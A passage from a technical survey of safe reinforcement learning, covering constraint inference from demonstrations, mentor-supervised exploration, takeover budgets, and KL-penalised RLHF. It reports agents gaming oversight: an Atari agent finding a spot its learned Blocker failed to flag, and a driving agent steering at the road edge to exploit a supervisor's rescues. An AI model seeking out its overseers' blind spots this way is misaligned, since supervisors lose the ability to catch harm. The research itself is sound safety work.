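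That is enough for the mentor's own task, but a wrong constraint can cause problems in the next one. Learners usually act with some randomness, so they occasionally visit every state they can reach. The constraint player can then distinguish the learner from the mentor by forbidding every state the mentor didn't visit, just as someone might conclude from the courier's record that the ring road is forbidden.

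The multi-task version of the game reduces this problem by using mentors with different goals. The mentors share the environment and the constraint, but each has its own known reward. In every round, one learner per task seeks reward under the same cost function, and the constraint player chooses the next cost function by adding up the differences between learners and mentors over all tasks. A candidate cost function now scores worse if it forbids a place that some mentor uses. Each learner also has its own penalty weight on the shared cost, so the method can handle the two couriers whose behaviour no single penalty could explain.

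Kim and colleagues tried inferring the constraint from mentors' behaviour in a maze whose walls were invisible to the learner. The learner, a four-legged robot, could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. The mentors showed how to reach ten different goals. After one round, the learner matched the mentors' reward and cost on all ten tasks, and over further rounds the method recovered most of the maze. With recordings for only one goal, the method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks. Inferring ten constraints separately and then combining them didn't work either.

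Identifying the cost function exactly would help the learner with a task that no mentor has performed, but it requires as many different optimal mentors as there are state-action pairs, and each must incur as much cost as the constraint allows. A grid with 100 cells and 4 actions would need 400 mentors. Kim and colleagues also prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. After enough tasks, the learner's reward and cost on a new one are, on average, nearly as good as a mentor's. The required number of tasks grows with the square of the episode length, and the learner may still do badly on some tasks because the result holds only on average.

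### Every mixture of safe policies is safe

The game requires the learner to know what each mentor was trying to achieve. CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, requires the learner to know only that the mentors were safe.

The method describes a policy $\pi$ by its feature expectations $f(\pi)$, which are the expected totals of a few chosen quantities, such as speed or time spent close to another car. It assumes that the expected cost is a weighted sum of these totals, $\phi \cdot f(\pi)$, with unknown weights $\phi$. When there are finitely many states and actions, this assumption always holds if the occupancy measure is used as the features.

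If two mentors have policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and a third policy has feature expectations that mix theirs in the proportions $w$ and $1-w$, its expected cost is

$$\phi \cdot \left(w f(\pi_1) + (1-w) f(\pi_2)\right) = w V_c^{\pi_1} + (1-w) V_c^{\pi_2} \le b$$

The inequality holds because both mentors are within the budget. It holds for every cost that both mentors keep within its budget, so the learner doesn't need to know the costs, the budgets, or how many constraints there are.

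CoCoRL uses this fact in four steps.

1. It estimates each mentor's feature expectations by averaging over the mentor's recordings.
2. It constructs the convex hull of the results, the smallest convex region that contains them all.
3. It turns each flat face of the hull into a cost and a budget.
4. It adds the reward for the new task and solves the resulting CMDP.

Suppose one courier takes the fast route on 10% of mornings and another on 25%, and the true budget allows it on 30%. The hull contains every rate from 10% to 25%. Its two faces limit fast trips to 25% of mornings and slow trips to 90%. If the fast route earns 1 and the slow route earns 0, the robot takes the fast route on 25% of mornings and earns 0.25 per morning on average, which is 0.05 less than the best safe policy.

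If the customer moves to the slow route, the limit on slow trips forces the robot to keep going through the crowd on 10% of mornings for no reward, so it earns 0.9 when it could safely earn 1. A method with access to the couriers' rewards could discard this limit, because couriers who earn more on the fast route don't need a constraint to keep them off the slow one.

No larger set is guaranteed to be safe. Suppose the robot considers a rate of 27%. In one possible world, the true constraints are exactly the two faces of the hull, so only rates from 10% to 25% are safe. The best rate there is 25% for a courier rewarded for fast trips and 10% for one rewarded for slow trips, so both produce the same records as in the real world. Since the robot can't tell the two worlds apart, any method that allows 27% is unsafe in one of them. Lindner and colleagues use the same construction for any policy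 outside any hull.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only lets a learner replay what its mentors did, so it may perform very badly on a new task. How far this is true depends on the features. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best point in the hull is always at one of its corners, and every corner represents a mentor's behaviour. This is why the robot above did no better than the 25% courier. But if the features leave out which way a car turns, the hull doesn't restrict the car's direction.

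Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with an imitator in grid worlds of 100 cells, where constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten of the cells. The imitator had exact copies of the mentors' policies and used the best one for each new goal. It did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the original grid, where 20% of the agent's moves were random. When the moves became fully reliable, the imitator's policies broke the constraints but CoCoRL's did not. A limit on feature expectations still applies when actions have different effects, but a policy that met the limit before may no longer do so.

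With enough varied mentors, the hull grows until it contains the best safe policy. Lindner and colleagues prove this for future tasks from the same distribution as the mentors' tasks, if the mentors are optimal or nearly so. Their bound on the number of mentors needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has. The robot's safe set has two, at 0% and 30%, and 146 optimal couriers are enough to keep the chance of losing any reward on a new task below 5%. With ten features and ten constraints there may be around 100,000 corners, and the bound rises to about 29 million mentors. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In the driving simulator, CoCoRL earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations.

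The safety guarantee holds only with exact feature expectations, and a finite record gives only estimates. Over 100 mornings, the 25% courier has about a 10% chance of making more than 30 fast trips. If that happens, the robot would accept a rate above the true budget. Longer records reduce the error. A learner can also shrink the hull to allow for uncertainty, but this takes more computation and may leave a very small safe set.

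### Where failure becomes inevitable

A careful mentor avoids both failures and the states that inevitably lead to them. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Mohamad Qadri and colleagues prove that constraint inference therefore recovers the backward reachable tube, not just the failure set. For a car among trees, the failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which the car can no longer be sure of avoiding one.

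A mentor who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, since entering it would lead to a crash. A mentor who stays out of the tube never hits a tree, because the tube contains the failure set. The rules "don't hit a tree" and "don't enter the tube" therefore have the same best policy, so an observer can't tell from a record of safe driving which rule the mentor had in mind.

Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two sets the game recovers. In the first round the learner has no constraint, and because it keeps some randomness it visits every state at least occasionally. They assume that the mentor also acts with some randomness, so it visits every state outside the tube. The constraint player scores a state by comparing how often each visits it:

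$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\text{how often the learner visits } s}{\text{how often the mentor visits } s}$$

The score is infinite exactly in the tube, the set of states the mentor never visits. With many tasks, no single mentor has to visit every safe state, as long as the mentors together visit them all.

To test this, they simulated a car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it about. One version could change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. They ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task game on about 200 demonstrations for each car and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The inferred sets resembled the tubes, which were little more than the obstacle for the agile car and noticeably larger for the other. Many earlier experiments used agile robots, which may be why researchers thought they were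 recovering the failure set.

Different brakes can greatly change the size of the tube. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if it can brake half as hard. A mentor in the car with weak brakes never drives at that speed within 20 metres of a wall. A car with strong brakes that obeyed the constraint inferred from this mentor would keep twice as far away as it needs to, and might find no permitted path in a narrow yard.

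A constraint inferred from the car with strong brakes would allow the other car to be 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, where a crash is certain. A learner that plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes would still avoid the wall, because every crash ends in a forbidden state. Checking only whether the present state is allowed would not prevent the crash. Qadri and colleagues did not test transfer between machines, but their analysis assumes a learner that plans ahead, so the harm they predict is excessive caution or having no permitted policy. They suggest inferring constraints from machines with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid, which should come closer to the failure set.

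The tube is more useful than the failure set for some purposes, such as building a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's action only when the action would take the machine out of a safe region. That region must exclude every state from which failure is unavoidable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses an inferred constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a filter on the labels. In four simulated systems, including a pendulum and a quadrotor, the filter did about as well as one trained on the true labels. But the method starts from a reference controller that ignores safety, and treats the mentor's departures from it as evidence of danger. If the mentor departs for any other reason, the filter becomes too restrictive.

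### Mentors who want different things

The game assumes that someone has recorded what each mentor wanted. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop this assumption. Unlike CoCoRL, their method, MOCI, tries to infer the mentors' preferences as well as the constraint. It starts with a set of trajectories from different kinds of mentor. It estimates which kind produced each trajectory, fits a reward function for each kind, and marks as forbidden the unvisited states whose removal makes the whole set most probable. It then repeats these steps with the improved estimates.

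The test of MOCI used a grid of 36 cells and 20 trajectories, half from a mentor who prefers grass and half from one who prefers rocks. Neither mentor may enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several dry cells that neither mentor had crossed. Even with two sets of preferences, the trajectories left parts of the grid unexplored, so MOCI had the same fault as the older methods.

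Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, deal with gaps in the record by choosing what the mentor should demonstrate next. Their learner represents the unknown constraint as a Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The learner finds where the boundary of the unsafe region is most uncertain and picks a start and a goal on either side of that place. The mentor then takes the shortest safe path between them, which should run along that part of the boundary.

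| Simulated system | Points misclassified, chosen demonstrations | Points misclassified, random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, obstacle 1 | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 2 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Unicycle, obstacle 3 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Quadcopter | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The method also did better than random choice on a real robot arm. However, it may choose a start for the mentor that is close to a danger the method has not yet located. The experiments usually required only a 55% estimated probability that a start or goal was safe, and sometimes only 30%, so a human mentor would need to be free to refuse.

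### Learning without unsafe examples

Demonstrations of safe behaviour contain no examples of unsafe behaviour. The game gets such examples by letting its learner behave unsafely, and some offline methods get them from recordings of policies that may have broken the constraint. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhouyu Zhang, Glen Chou and Chih-Yuan Chiu use imagined unsafe behaviour instead.

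CF-KKT first learns a model of the environment's dynamics from the mentor's recordings. It then takes a short stretch of a recording, changes the mentor's actions at random, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version yields more reward than the original, including the reward the agent can expect afterwards, CF-KKT treats the altered version as unsafe and trains a constraint network on it.

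The reasoning is the same as for the alley. If the altered stretch were safe, the mentor could have followed it, continued safely from there and earned more, so the mentor would not have been optimal. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a perfectly optimal mentor, a perfect model and exact values for future reward. With a learned model, it is only a rule of thumb and becomes less reliable further from the recordings.

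CF-KKT also uses the recordings. If a small change to the mentor's action would have earned more, a constraint must have prevented it. The method trains the network to satisfy a simplified form of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which express this requirement mathematically.

In four mazes, the researchers measured how well the inferred unsafe region matched the true one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, and ICSDICE, an offline method that also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour, averaged 0.43. A planner that used CF-KKT's constraint broke the true one on 4–9% of steps, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the controller cutting corners, since even a planner that knew the true walls broke the constraint on up to 6% of steps.

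On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. On one version of the four-legged robot, CF-KKT averaged 3 violations per 1,000-step episode, compared with 88 for ICSDICE. CF-KKT inferred its constraint from only the 50,000 recorded steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 steps from less safe policies.

### Returning to familiar states

SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, doesn't construct an explicit constraint. It learns how promising each action is, taking both reward and familiarity into account. A classifier estimates the probability $g(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the mentor's recordings, and the learner's reward there is

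$$g(s)\,r(s,a) + \left(1-g(s)\right)\log g(s)$$

In a familiar state, with $g$ near 1, the learner gets almost the full reward for the task. At $g = 0.1$ it gets a tenth of that reward and a penalty of about 2.1. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable action in the recordings, so it is less likely to leave familiar states in pursuit of a large reward. If it does leave, actions that lead back to familiar states are worth more than those that don't. A method that treats the whole trajectory as bad after one bad step gives the learner no such reason to go back.

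Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, with 40 human demonstrations per task. They compared it with VICRL, which infers a probability distribution over constraints, and with an imitator that receives no task reward. Each entry below gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Task | Human mentor | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitator | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 |
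| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than the imitator, the unconstrained learner and the method of Malik and colleagues on all four tasks. But the human mentors never incurred any cost, and no learner came close to that except VICRL on the circling task. On the last two tasks SafeQIL's reward was negative, so it avoided some of the cost without doing the task. Its cost for pressing buttons also varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 73.

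### Safety while the constraint is still unknown

None of these methods has a proven limit on the harm a learner does while it explores and the constraint is still uncertain. They differ in who has to act during that time.

| Method | Who acts during learning | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' game | The learner, under provisional constraints | Some learned policy is about as safe as the mentors |
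| CoCoRL | The learner, when it solves the inferred CMDP | Every policy in the hull is safe |
| SafeQIL | The learner | No bound on the true cost |
| CF-KKT | Nobody, since it uses recordings and a learned model | Better-paid alternatives are unsafe, in the ideal case |
| Qiu and colleagues | The mentor | No bound on errors in the constraint |
| MOCI | Nobody, since it already knows the dynamics | No bound on errors in the constraint |

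The game is the least suitable of these methods for a real street. If it starts without a constraint, its learner immediately pursues the behaviour that the mentors avoided, and the constraint player learns from the result. Kim and colleagues ran it in simulation, where this does no damage. SafeQIL also needs online experience, and its classifier has to learn to recognise unfamiliar states from the learner's own visits to them.

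CoCoRL's guarantee covers only the policy it returns, not the policies its optimiser tries during its search. In the driving simulator, the optimiser relied heavily on random exploration to find a first policy inside the hull. But the hull is complete before the learner acts, so a more careful algorithm could treat the hull's faces as stated budgets and try to stay within them from the first episode. It would need a strictly safe policy to start from, which the mentors can supply if they differ enough to give the hull some width. If one courier takes the fast route on 10% of mornings and another on 25%, the robot could start by taking it on 17.5%, well inside both limits.

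## Giving a constrained learner a mentor

A learner with a cost signal and a budget can still benefit from a mentor, because it has to act before it knows which actions are costly. In the methods below, the learner continues to maximise reward, and the mentor makes its exploration safer.

### The mentor as a safe starting policy

OptPess-LP keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget, but only if the learner starts with a strictly safe policy whose expected cost is known. A careful mentor can supply the policy. Suppose the courier takes the fast route on 10% of mornings and the budget is 0.3. The courier's expected cost is 0.1, which leaves 0.2 of slack for experiments.

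The robot still has to find out that the courier's cost is 0.1. It can average the recorded costs of the courier's mornings, and the only dangerous error is an average that is too low. If each morning's cost lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of $n$ mornings falls more than $\varepsilon$ below the true expected cost:

$$\Pr(\text{average too low by more than } \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

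With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this chance drops to 1% at $n = \ln(100)/(2 \times 0.1^2) \approx 230.3$, so 231 mornings are enough. If the average is 0.1, the robot can be 99% confident that the courier's expected cost is at most 0.2.

That leaves only half the slack. An untried route might cost 1 every time, so if the robot knew that the courier's cost was 0.1, it could try such a route on 22% of mornings and follow the courier's policy on the rest. If it has to allow for a cost of 0.2, the share falls to 12.5%. Halving the error to 0.05 would take 922 mornings.

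A learner that doesn't know the slack in advance also has to decide when to stop measuring. Liu and colleagues have it run the safe policy until the gap between the budget and the average cost is at least three times the margin of error. It then adds the margin to the average and uses the result as the policy's cost. With high probability, this leaves at least half the true slack, so the main term of OptPess-LP's regret bound at most doubles. For a robot that will work for 10,000 mornings with a 1% allowed chance of error, this rule requires about 3,300 mornings of measurement instead of 231, mainly because the margin has to be valid on every morning when the robot might stop measuring. The courier can work these mornings as usual, as long as someone records the costs.

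After that, the robot has to carry out the courier's policy itself, using a clone that copies the courier imperfectly. If the clone chooses differently from the courier on up to 5% of mornings, its cost may be 0.05 higher. With the uncertainty about the courier added, the robot has to allow for a cost of 0.25, so it can try an unknown route on only one morning in 15. It could instead measure the clone's cost directly, which would include the copying error, but then the clone has to work unsupervised for hundreds of mornings before anyone knows that it is safe.

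The newest guarantees of zero violation have the same requirement. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that balances several rewards, such as speed and energy use. One of their algorithms explores safely without knowing how the user will weigh the rewards, and can later compute a safe policy for any weighting without acting again. It needs a strictly safe policy and that policy's costs at the start. For a self-driving car, they suggest using a cautious rule-based controller as the safe policy. The mentor doesn't have to share the user's priorities, because the learner relies on it only for safety. As with a single reward, the learner can estimate unknown costs without any violations, but if it has to find the safe policy itself, it can only keep the total violation bounded.

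A mentor who worked under a looser constraint, such as a courier whose old employer allowed a cost of 0.5, may not be a safe enough starting point for the robot. The courier can still show the robot how to earn reward, but the robot then needs another way to stay safe.

### Takeovers as the cost

The budget and the safe policy both require a cost function written by hand. A mentor who supervises the learner can replace that function. The cost is 1 whenever the mentor takes over and 0 otherwise, so the budget limits how often the mentor has to take over, and nobody has to define harm in advance.

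Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, prove that such a limit can also keep the learner safe after the mentor leaves. They consider harms that end the episode, such as a crash. Imagine the same learner with and without the mentor, with the same random events. The two runs are identical until the first takeover. A run without the mentor can therefore end in harm only if the mentor would have stepped in or would have failed to prevent the harm:

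$$\Pr(\text{harm alone}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{takeovers}] + \Pr(\text{harm despite the mentor})$$

If the learner needs 0.2 takeovers per episode and still comes to harm in 5% of episodes, its chance of coming to harm in an episode without the mentor is at most 25%. A limit on takeovers has to be much tighter to be useful for a serious hazard than to save the mentor's time.

While the mentor is present, safety depends only on the mentor. The learner is perfectly safe in training if the mentor steps in on every path to a harmful state before the learner reaches it, even if the learner exceeds its limit on mentor takeovers.

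### Blocking catastrophes in video games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of supervised exploration that penalized the agent for blocked actions but used no budget. A person watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person for the rest of training.

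The researchers decided what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, the agent's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the agent was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. In both games, the supervised agent learned to play well without causing a catastrophe, while an unsupervised agent caused more than ten thousand.

The penalty was not enough without the blocking. Another agent received penalties larger than all the reward it could earn in a game of Pong, but nobody blocked its actions, and it never entirely stopped trying the catastrophic ones. As it continued to learn, it forgot how bad they were. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its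 most probable action. An agent that keeps learning may therefore always need a supervisor.

In Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level, which earned more points than the harder second one. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate twentyfold, to one in 10,000 frames, which was 50 times lower than without supervision. A learner that maximises reward will in effect search for dangers that the mentor, or a program that imitates the mentor, fails to detect.

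The required supervision time is the time per frame, times the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, times the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The middle number was small only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. So a cautious starting policy makes exploration safer but makes training a replacement for the human supervisor much slower.

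A last-moment correction could prevent every catastrophe in these tests. But someone supervising a car on an icy road may have to step in long before the danger is visible.

### Learning to drive with a supervisor

An agent whose mentor always rescues it has little reason to drive well. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, therefore put an explicit limit on takeovers. Their method, EGPO, solves

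$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{takeovers}] \le C$$

with a moving price on takeovers. The usual price update made training unstable, so they added terms that respond to the size of the current excess and to how fast it is changing. Without these terms, the final agent's success rate dropped from 85% to 67%.

The mentor is a trained driving program. It takes over when its policy gives the agent's action a probability (strictly, a probability density) below a threshold $\eta$. The reasoning is that a careful mentor rarely does anything dangerous, so an action it takes fairly often can't be very dangerous. If the mentor acts unsafely with probability at most $\epsilon$ and would choose a given action at least 5% of the time, that action is unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon/0.05 = 20\epsilon$.

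Peng and colleagues turn this into a bound on the expected number of failures in training, where a discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right)$$

$K_\eta$ is the largest number of actions that the mentor accepts in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K_\eta = 1$, the bound falls below 0.01 only if the mentor errs less than once in about 1.2 million steps.

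Like Kosoy's delegative agent, EGPO's agent can take an accepted action much more often than the mentor does, so the rule doesn't enforce a budget on average cost.

EGPO did well in a driving simulator where each collision added 1 to the cost. After training, the agent reached its destination in 85% of test drives without the mentor, nearly as often as the mentor (86%), and had fewer collisions per drive (0.56 against 1.26). A driver trained by behavioral cloning had only 0.13 collisions per drive but completed 57% of its drives, at about half the speed. Collisions during EGPO's training were close to zero. However, the mentor had learned to drive in the simulator with a constrained method, and the comparison leaves out the collisions from that training. With weaker mentors, which completed 60% and 30% of their drives, the agent had more collisions in training.

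When the researchers removed the limit on takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. This earned reward in training because the mentor took over each time and drove well. The agent failed every test when it drove without the mentor.

### A human supervisor and no reward

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) replaces the driving program with a person and gives the agent neither a reward nor a collision signal. The method, HACO, learns a value function from the person's takeovers, assigning high values to the person's actions and low values to the actions the person overrode. The agent maximises this value, explores freely wherever the person permits it, and receives a penalty for causing a takeover.

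People often react late, so the agent may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes the wheel. A fixed penalty would then punish the correction. HACO's penalty depends on how different the two actions were:

$$1 - \cos(\text{agent's action}, \text{person's action})$$

The agent receives the penalty only at the first step of a takeover, and the penalty is zero if the agent and the mentor were steering and braking in the same proportion. With a fixed penalty of 1, the agent learned to stay parked at the start. With no penalty, it drove toward the edge of the road, as EGPO's agent did when EGPO's limit was removed.

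Li and colleagues compared HACO with learners that had access to the reward and the collision cost. The first two in the table put a weight on the cost, and the third has a fixed penalty for collisions in its reward.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 11.6 | 51% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
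| SAC with a fixed penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |

The learner with the fixed penalty drove about as well as HACO in the end, but it had about 90 times as many collisions, mostly because it trained for much longer. Per step, it collided only about three times as often, even though HACO had a person at the wheel. The mentor helped here mainly by greatly reducing how much practice the agent needed.

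The person acted on 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or 28%, in a session of about 50 minutes. Long, infrequent takeovers led to a success rate of 40%, much worse than short, frequent ones. People usually slowed the car to get it out of trouble, and the agent picked up this habit, so it drove slowly and gave way too often at intersections. People driving on their own completed 98% of their drives and averaged 0.16 violations per drive, compared with 0.79 for HACO.

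### Safeguards that don't know the task

A supervisor has to recognise danger but doesn't have to be good at the learner's task. In CISR, a method from Turchetta and colleagues, an automatic teacher has a set of safeguards. Each safeguard consists of the states that trigger it and a controller that moves the learner from those states to a safe one. The learner uses a Lagrangian method to maximise reward under a limit on these rescues.

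The teacher decides which safeguard to use at each stage of training. It tries a schedule on one learner, measures how well that learner performs at the end, and tries a better schedule on the next. In a simulated Moon landing, the narrow safeguard confined the spacecraft to a small region above the landing pad, and the wide one let it go farther.

| Safeguard during training | Average crashes in training | Successful landings afterwards |
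|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Schedule chosen by the teacher | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The schedule started with the narrow safeguard to help the learner find the pad quickly, then switched to the wide one, which was closer to real conditions. It also worked for learners with noisy sensors, so a teacher could develop a schedule in simulation and use it on physical robots. The learner almost never crashed during training, but once trained it still failed in 10.5% of test landings, too many for it to land safely without the safeguards.

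The trigger for a safeguard can also come from estimates of future cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) use a fallback policy that takes over when the learner's action looks too much worse than the fallback's own choice. The comparison assumes that the fallback acts from the next step on. If the system allows an action only when it adds at most $\eta$ to the expected future cost, the additions over an episode of $H$ steps come to at most

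$$V_c^{\text{supervised}} \le V_c^{\text{fallback}} + H\eta$$

A threshold of 0.002 therefore keeps the supervised learner within budget when the fallback has a cost of 0.1, the budget is 0.3 and episodes last 100 steps. Unlike EGPO's rule, this one measures the cost of a disagreement, so it permits harmless actions that the mentor would never choose. But it requires accurate cost estimates, which are least reliable in states the learner has never visited.

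### Calling for a rescue

Supervisors who decide when to step in have to watch the agent all the time. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues instead have the agent call for help when it judges that it is stuck, for example because a robot arm has pushed a mug out of reach. A person then puts everything back, and the agent continues.

The agent has to recognise such states, so the person also labels some of its recent history. Once the agent gets stuck, every later state is also stuck, so the person only has to find the moment it happened. They can do this with a binary search, checking the middle of the record, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a record of 25,000 steps, the person can label every state with about 15 checks. The agent trains a classifier on the labels and treats the states that the classifier marks as stuck as worse than any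 ordinary outcome.

The method needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels on a task of moving a mug around a table, and 124 resets and about 2,100 labels on a peg insertion task. This was roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps. On a simulated running robot, it needed about as many resets as a method given a label at every step showing whether the robot had fallen over, but it used fewer than 9,000 labels instead of 3 million.

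This kind of help comes after the mistake, so it works only for damage that a person can undo. A person can pick up a mug that the agent has dropped and can't retrieve, but a reset doesn't help if the mug breaks. The agent also learns about stuck states by getting into them. After calling for help, it may take random actions for a while to collect more examples, which would be reckless anywhere but in simulation.

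### Closeness as a constraint

A learner can also stay safe by remaining close to what the mentor does, without a cost signal and without supervision. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^m) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^m(a)}$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. It is zero if the two policies match, and infinite if the learner sometimes does something the mentor never does. Over an episode, the divergences at each step add up along the paths the learner takes.

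A limit on the divergence also limits every cost, including costs that nobody has measured. If an episode's cost lies between 0 and $R$ and the total divergence is at most $\kappa$, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$V_c^{\pi} \le V_c^{m} + R\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.08$, the extra cost is at most 0.2, which equals the slack of the courier who goes fast on 10% of mornings. The robot may then go fast on up to about 24% of mornings. This is safe but below the best safe rate of 30%, which would need a $\kappa$ of about 0.154. In return for this lower rate, the guarantee covers any hazard on which the courier leaves the same slack.

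The guarantee is worthless if the mentor is unsafe. For such mentors, Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, combine a limit on divergence with a separate limit on cost. Each update of their algorithm, SPACE, has three steps:

1. The learner changes its policy slightly to earn more reward.
2. If the new policy is too far from the mentor's, the learner moves it to the nearest policy within the allowed distance.
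3. If the result exceeds the cost budget, the learner moves it to the nearest policy that meets the budget.

The allowed distance starts small and grows whenever the last update raised the cost or lowered the reward. How much it grows depends on the squared difference between the current cost and the budget, which ensures that some policy can satisfy both limits. A courier who goes fast on half of all mornings would guide the robot at first, and the robot could move away from the courier's behavior as it learned the budget of 0.3.

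Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on two simulated robot tasks, two traffic-control tasks and a racing game, where the car was allowed to brake at most five times. It was the only method that ended within the cost limit on every task. On average, it earned 40% more reward than the other methods, with a tenth of the violations. In the racing game, the mentor was a policy trained on recordings of a human player, and it drove very badly. SPACE's learner first moved its policy closer to the mentor's and then away from it. When the researchers kept the allowed distance from the mentor fixed on one of the robot tasks, the learner earned less than half as much reward.

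SPACE doesn't keep every episode safe. Its updates use approximations of the reward and the limits, and the learner often started above the cost limit and came down to it during training. The allowed distance is also not guaranteed to become large enough to include the best safe policy.

### Reference models in language-model training

Developers of language models use closeness on a large scale. They first train a model to imitate text written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original imitator, called the reference model:

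$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each response $y$ by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Unlike a fixed-weight penalty on cost, this penalty can produce a mixed policy. With the 10% courier as the reference and a reward of 1 for a fast trip, $\beta = 0.74$ makes the robot go fast on 30% of mornings. But the result depends on the size of the reward. If a fast trip earns 2 instead of 1, the same $\beta$ makes the robot go fast on 62% of mornings, more than twice the budget. With a limit on the divergence instead, the policy would not shift with the reward in this way.

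The penalty also does little to prevent behaviour that is rare under the reference model when responses are long. If the model's divergence from the reference is only 0.05 per word, the total over a 200-word response is 10. A policy with that divergence can *always* do something that the reference model does once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, responses. Pinsker's bound gives no information at this divergence.

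*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) adds an explicit limit on expected cost to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness ratings train a reward model, and the harmlessness ratings train a cost model. The language model then maximises reward within the limit, with a penalty on cost whose weight changes during training and the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is a CMDP in which people's judgements supply the cost signal.

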